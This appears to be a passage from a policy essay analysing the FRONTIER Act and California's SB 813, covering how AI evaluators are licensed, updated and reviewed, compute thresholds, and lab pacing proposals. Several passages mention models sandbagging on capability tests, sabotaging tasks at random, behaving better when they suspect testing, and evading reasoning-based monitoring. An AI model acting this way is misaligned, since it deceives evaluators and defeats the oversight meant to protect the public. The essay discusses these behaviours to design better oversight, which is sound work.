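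That reply is good when the government chooses the goal. But the FRONTIER Act sets the goal that a model's benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, and leaves the weighing to the evaluator. The evaluator would have to decide, for example, how many expected deaths a better medicine could justify, which is the kind of "deeply value-laden" choice that Hadfield and Clark want to keep in public hands. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would license evaluators could partly correct this with a regulation that sets a level of risk no benefit can justify.

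### Keeping evaluators' methods current

The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives includes several ways to update methods without a new law. Section 3(c)(2)(A)(iii) requires licence applicants to explain how their benchmarks and methods will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes". Applicants probably know better than any official which of their tests will go out of date first.

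However, the bill has no procedure for amending a plan after the Under Secretary approves it, and an evaluator can lose its licence if it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work. A cautious applicant will therefore promise something vague, such as a quarterly review of its methods. California's SB 813, in the text on GovBuddy, instead lets an evaluator change its methods first and describe the change in its next annual report, so the agency might not hear about a bad change for a year.

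An office could have evaluators give two weeks' notice of a change and let them go ahead unless it objects. It should review proposals to drop tests more closely than proposals to add them, because dropping a test is an easy way to become more lenient.

Section 3(c)(2)(C)(v) requires the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence after finding that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for checking that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Under Secretary doesn't have to prove misconduct or wait for an accident, so an honest evaluator can lose its licence if its tools no longer work.

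Evaluators tend to use the same methods, so if models stopped writing out their reasoning, every evaluator that relied on reading it would be out of date at about the same time. The Under Secretary would have to either revoke all their licences, leaving developers with nobody to hire, or avoid finding that the method was outdated. But US administrative law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking its licence. The Under Secretary could therefore name the outdated method and give evaluators 90 days to replace it. If several years passed without any such notice, the clause would almost certainly not be working, since some methods will have gone out of date by then.

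Supplemental reports are the fastest mechanism in the bill. Under section 5(i), an evaluator must report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the fixes it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. The developer then has seven days to reply to the evaluator, which has another seven to give its opinion of the reply. The government should have everything within four weeks of the evaluator's determination.

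But the seven days don't start until the evaluator "determines" that something has changed. An evaluator with doubts about a client can keep investigating for months without missing a deadline. A better rule would count the days from an event that outsiders can see. For example, it could give the evaluator 14 days after each new release to confirm or withdraw its last finding.

Section 3(c)(2)(D) provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel can report that a test has stopped working long before anyone could rewrite a regulation. But most people qualified to serve work for an evaluator, a lab or a government, so many would be judging a competitor or a former colleague. Applicants also can't easily predict what a panel will accept. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help with both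 problems. US law on advisory committees generally requires balanced membership and advance notice of meetings, which makes panels fairer but somewhat slower.

### Review dates, expiry dates and provisional licences

The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have required a commission to review its standards "at least annually". According to the Assembly committee's staff analysis, the bill's author agreed to change this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing as its standards multiplied. The final law kept "regularly" for the agency's review of its own criteria.

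The concern was reasonable, since an office with 40 standards would have to finish a review nearly every week. But "regularly" sets no deadline, and a review every ten years would arguably qualify. An office could set different intervals for different subjects, such as six months for test methods and three years for rules on conflicts of interest.

The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the rules on developers' safety frameworks every year and a review of the thresholds that decide which companies it covers every two years, but it doesn't require any review of the rules on licensing evaluators. The Under Secretary could leave those rules unchanged indefinitely, even though they depend on methods that go out of date quickly. A compulsory review can still end with a decision to change nothing, so the law should also require the office to publish its reasons.

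Neither law puts an expiry date on an evaluator's approval. The FRONTIER Act does set expiry dates for emergency orders against developers, and each renewal of a final order must rest on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The same rule would suit evaluators. A licence could expire after two years unless the evaluator passed a new seeded test, so nobody would have to accuse the evaluator of being out of date.

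Expiry dates can produce queues, as they did for medical devices in the EU. Under US law, a licence holder that applies for renewal on time can generally keep working until the agency decides. This protects good evaluators from delays, but it also lets outdated ones keep working for as long as the delays last. An office could shorten the queues by spreading expiry dates over the year.

Neither law offers a provisional licence, which would let a promising evaluator start limited work while the office checked its first few reports. The closest American example is a multiyear pilot in Connecticut, which AI Frontiers reports was set up by a law passed this spring. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five evaluators, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. SB 813's June version also allowed voluntary pilots to test its standards, but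 the final law doesn't mention pilots.

If Congress added provisional licences to the FRONTIER Act, it would need to exclude them from two of the Act's rules. Otherwise, provisionally licensed evaluators would apparently get the same immunity from lawsuits as fully licensed ones, and a provisional licence could start the one-year countdown to compulsory hiring before the office knew whether the evaluator was competent. Temporary approval also tends to become permanent, because regulators find it hard to reject an evaluator that already has several clients.

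### A computing threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise that figure but not lower it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

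The bill covers some of these models because it counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A lab therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages. If Anthropic's figures leave out any of those stages, more of its models would be covered than its report suggests.

But the bill doesn't clearly count the computing used to train a model's teacher. In a technique called distillation, a lab trains a very large model, the teacher, and then trains a smaller one, the student, on its answers. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the student 2 × 10²⁵, the student would probably fall below the threshold even if it had learned most of the teacher's dangerous skills. The drafters evidently knew about distillation, because an emergency order against one model also covers later models trained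 largely on its outputs, but they didn't put a similar rule in the definition of a frontier model.

Anthropic would probably still be covered, since a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. It would still have to hire a licensed evaluator, but the evaluator and the government could do less about models below the threshold, because most of the bill's duties apply only to frontier models. Suppose a lab's best model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The lab would not have to publish a safety report when it released the model, or tell the government if someone stole its weights, and the Secretary could not suspend the model with an emergency order. A newcomer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the bill.

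States might not be able to fill this gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new incident-reporting duties for any "AI model", including models that the federal duty doesn't cover. But its ban on using other federal powers to restrict a model applies only to frontier models. The federal government could therefore use export controls or similar powers against a dangerous model below the threshold, which is the kind of improvisation the bill is supposed to end.

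Section 3(f) is also inconsistent. In setting the threshold, the Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it because they let labs get the same ability from less computing. But the bill's first review of the threshold, due in two years, could decide only whether to raise it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ by the time of that review.

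Cheaper hardware could eventually put many harmless models above the threshold, which is a good reason to allow increases. King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold. He would also cover any model that scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce.

### Computing, capability or spending

Each possible trigger has a different weakness.

| Trigger | When officials can apply it | How a developer could stay below it | What it misses |
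|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Before training starts | Train a small model on a large one's answers | Efficient models |
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | After training, once someone runs the test | Test the model badly, or train it to score low | Dangers that no test covers |
| Company's spending on AI | Each month, from its accounts | Argue that some costs aren't for AI development | Dangerous models from small developers |

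Capability is closest to what the law is trying to control, but under a capability trigger, somebody has to test a model properly just to find out whether the law requires that testing. The developer would usually run that first test, and the sandbagging experiments showed how far a score can fall below a model's real ability. The benchmarks also need frequent replacement as models improve.

Officials can apply a computing threshold before a model exists, so safeguards can be in place during training and when staff begin using the model. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing above a computing threshold. Six months later, figures from his company are among the best evidence that such a threshold isn't enough.

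Spending is the hardest of the three to disguise, since accountants already check it. Better algorithms might let a frontier lab train a model for less, but the lab will probably still spend billions of dollars on research, staff and failed experiments. The bill already uses spending, but it covers only developers that meet both a spending and a revenue threshold, while King would cover a developer that meets either one.

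The best rule would probably combine tests of spending, capability and computing. Congress could use spending to decide which companies to cover, then cover each company's most capable models regardless of how much computing they took. A capability test would also cover a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. The computing threshold would still be a useful early warning, as long as officials could lower it.

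### Public notice and court review

If officials can change a rule in a week, most people affected by it will have no chance to criticise the change. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 813 didn't make clear whether the commission's standards had to go through the state's ordinary procedure for regulations, which includes public notice and comment, evidence requirements and court review. Without that procedure, it warned, the state might end up with "quasi-regulatory standards" that escaped the usual safeguards. The committee's staff thought the bill's author might want to require the ordinary procedure for the final adoption of standards.

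The final law doesn't mention the procedure, but the agency will probably have to follow it when setting criteria for evaluators, because California usually treats an agency's rules of general application as regulations unless the legislature exempts them. The agency would then have to allow at least 45 days for comments and send the criteria to the state's Office of Administrative Law, which has 30 working days to review them. Even a small change would take about three months, plus the time to draft it and answer comments.

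The Chamber represents companies that may benefit from slow rules, and it opposed the June version of SB 813 unless the author amended it. Its argument is still sound, and may matter more to people who have less influence than the Chamber's members. A university group might learn from a public notice that a new insurance requirement would put it out of business. Without a notice, officials would hear mainly from the AI companies' engineers, whom SB 813 includes in the agency's working groups.

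Section 3(a) of the FRONTIER Act applies the federal notice-and-comment procedure to every regulation under the bill. Officials in a hurry can issue informal guidelines instead. Guidelines have little legal force in most laws, but under section 5(q) an evaluator that meets its legal duties and follows the Under Secretary's "guidelines, or recommendations" cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct, the only ground on which an injured person could sue it. Advice that nobody outside the office had commented on could therefore help to defeat a victim's claim. Congress should at least require the Under Secretary to publish such advice.

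The bill's emergency orders show one way to act quickly and hear objections afterwards. The Secretary can restrict a model at once with a provisional order, and the developer can then demand a hearing and a decision within 30 days. No court may review the provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Delaying review in this way is defensible for an order that lasts at most 45 days and responds to an imminent catastrophe, but it would be much harder to defend for a rule that kept an evaluator out of work for a year.

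An office could use the full procedure to decide who can be an evaluator, what counts as a conflict of interest and how much risk is acceptable, and a faster one to change its list of approved tests. For a change to the list, it could take comments for three weeks, put the change into force, and let it lapse after a year unless it had completed the full procedure by then. An evaluator that lost work because of the change could go to court immediately. The office couldn't publish the contents of its seeded tests, because applicants would study them, but it could publish the skills they cover and the pass mark.

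Officials could call a rule technical just to avoid an argument about it. Raising the pass mark from 80% to 90%, for example, could force half the evaluators in the market to close, even though a pass mark looks technical. The office could also make the shortcut its normal way of making rules by repeatedly renewing temporary rules without completing the full procedure.

### Slowing the labs so that checks can keep up

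Governments could also narrow the gap by slowing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". That month, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter calling on all frontier labs to negotiate a joint pacing agreement that third parties could verify.

Amodei proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

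Anthropic itself has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, Parekh reports. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

The difference between 14 and 60 days matters a lot to an evaluator. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000 at random, as in the earlier example, and an evaluator can run 100 tasks a day, the chance of having seen no sabotage is about 25% after 14 days and about 0.2% after 60. This assumes that the evaluator has access from the first day and that the model doesn't behave better when it suspects a test.

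The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could give existing evaluators time to examine each model, but it wouldn't give a government time to build a certification scheme between one model and the next. Even California's minimum procedure for changing a regulation takes about that long, and licensing a new evaluator could take longer.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei had written in September that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this accusation. The charge has some basis. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors don't seem to have expected the plan to hurt the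 company, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

The charge applies less well to the waiting period. A wait for the strongest new models mainly delays whichever lab is ahead and gives the others time to catch up. It helps an established leader only if the law also makes it harder for competitors to reach the frontier. Much of this would depend on the details of the bill, especially which companies it covered and who wrote the requirements for evaluators.

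Other critics think the plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it might need six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would be more useful, but they would still total less than the 27 months that the FRONTIER Act could take to produce its first report from a licensed evaluator.

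Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI, which a waiting period cannot settle.

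People would also have to check that labs comply with any slowdown. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so an evaluator would have to search the records of a new model's work for anything that helped to build its successor. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as fixing a bug in software used for both safety tests and training. The evaluator would need access to the lab's internal logs, and enough independence to report a violation even if doing so might delay its client by two months.

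Legislators would also have to decide what ends the wait. If it ended when the evaluator filed a favourable report, the lab would have a strong reason to hire a quick and lenient evaluator. A fixed wait of 60 days would remove that reason, because an early report wouldn't let the lab start any sooner. The law could let the government extend the wait if the evaluator found a serious problem or didn't get the access it needed.
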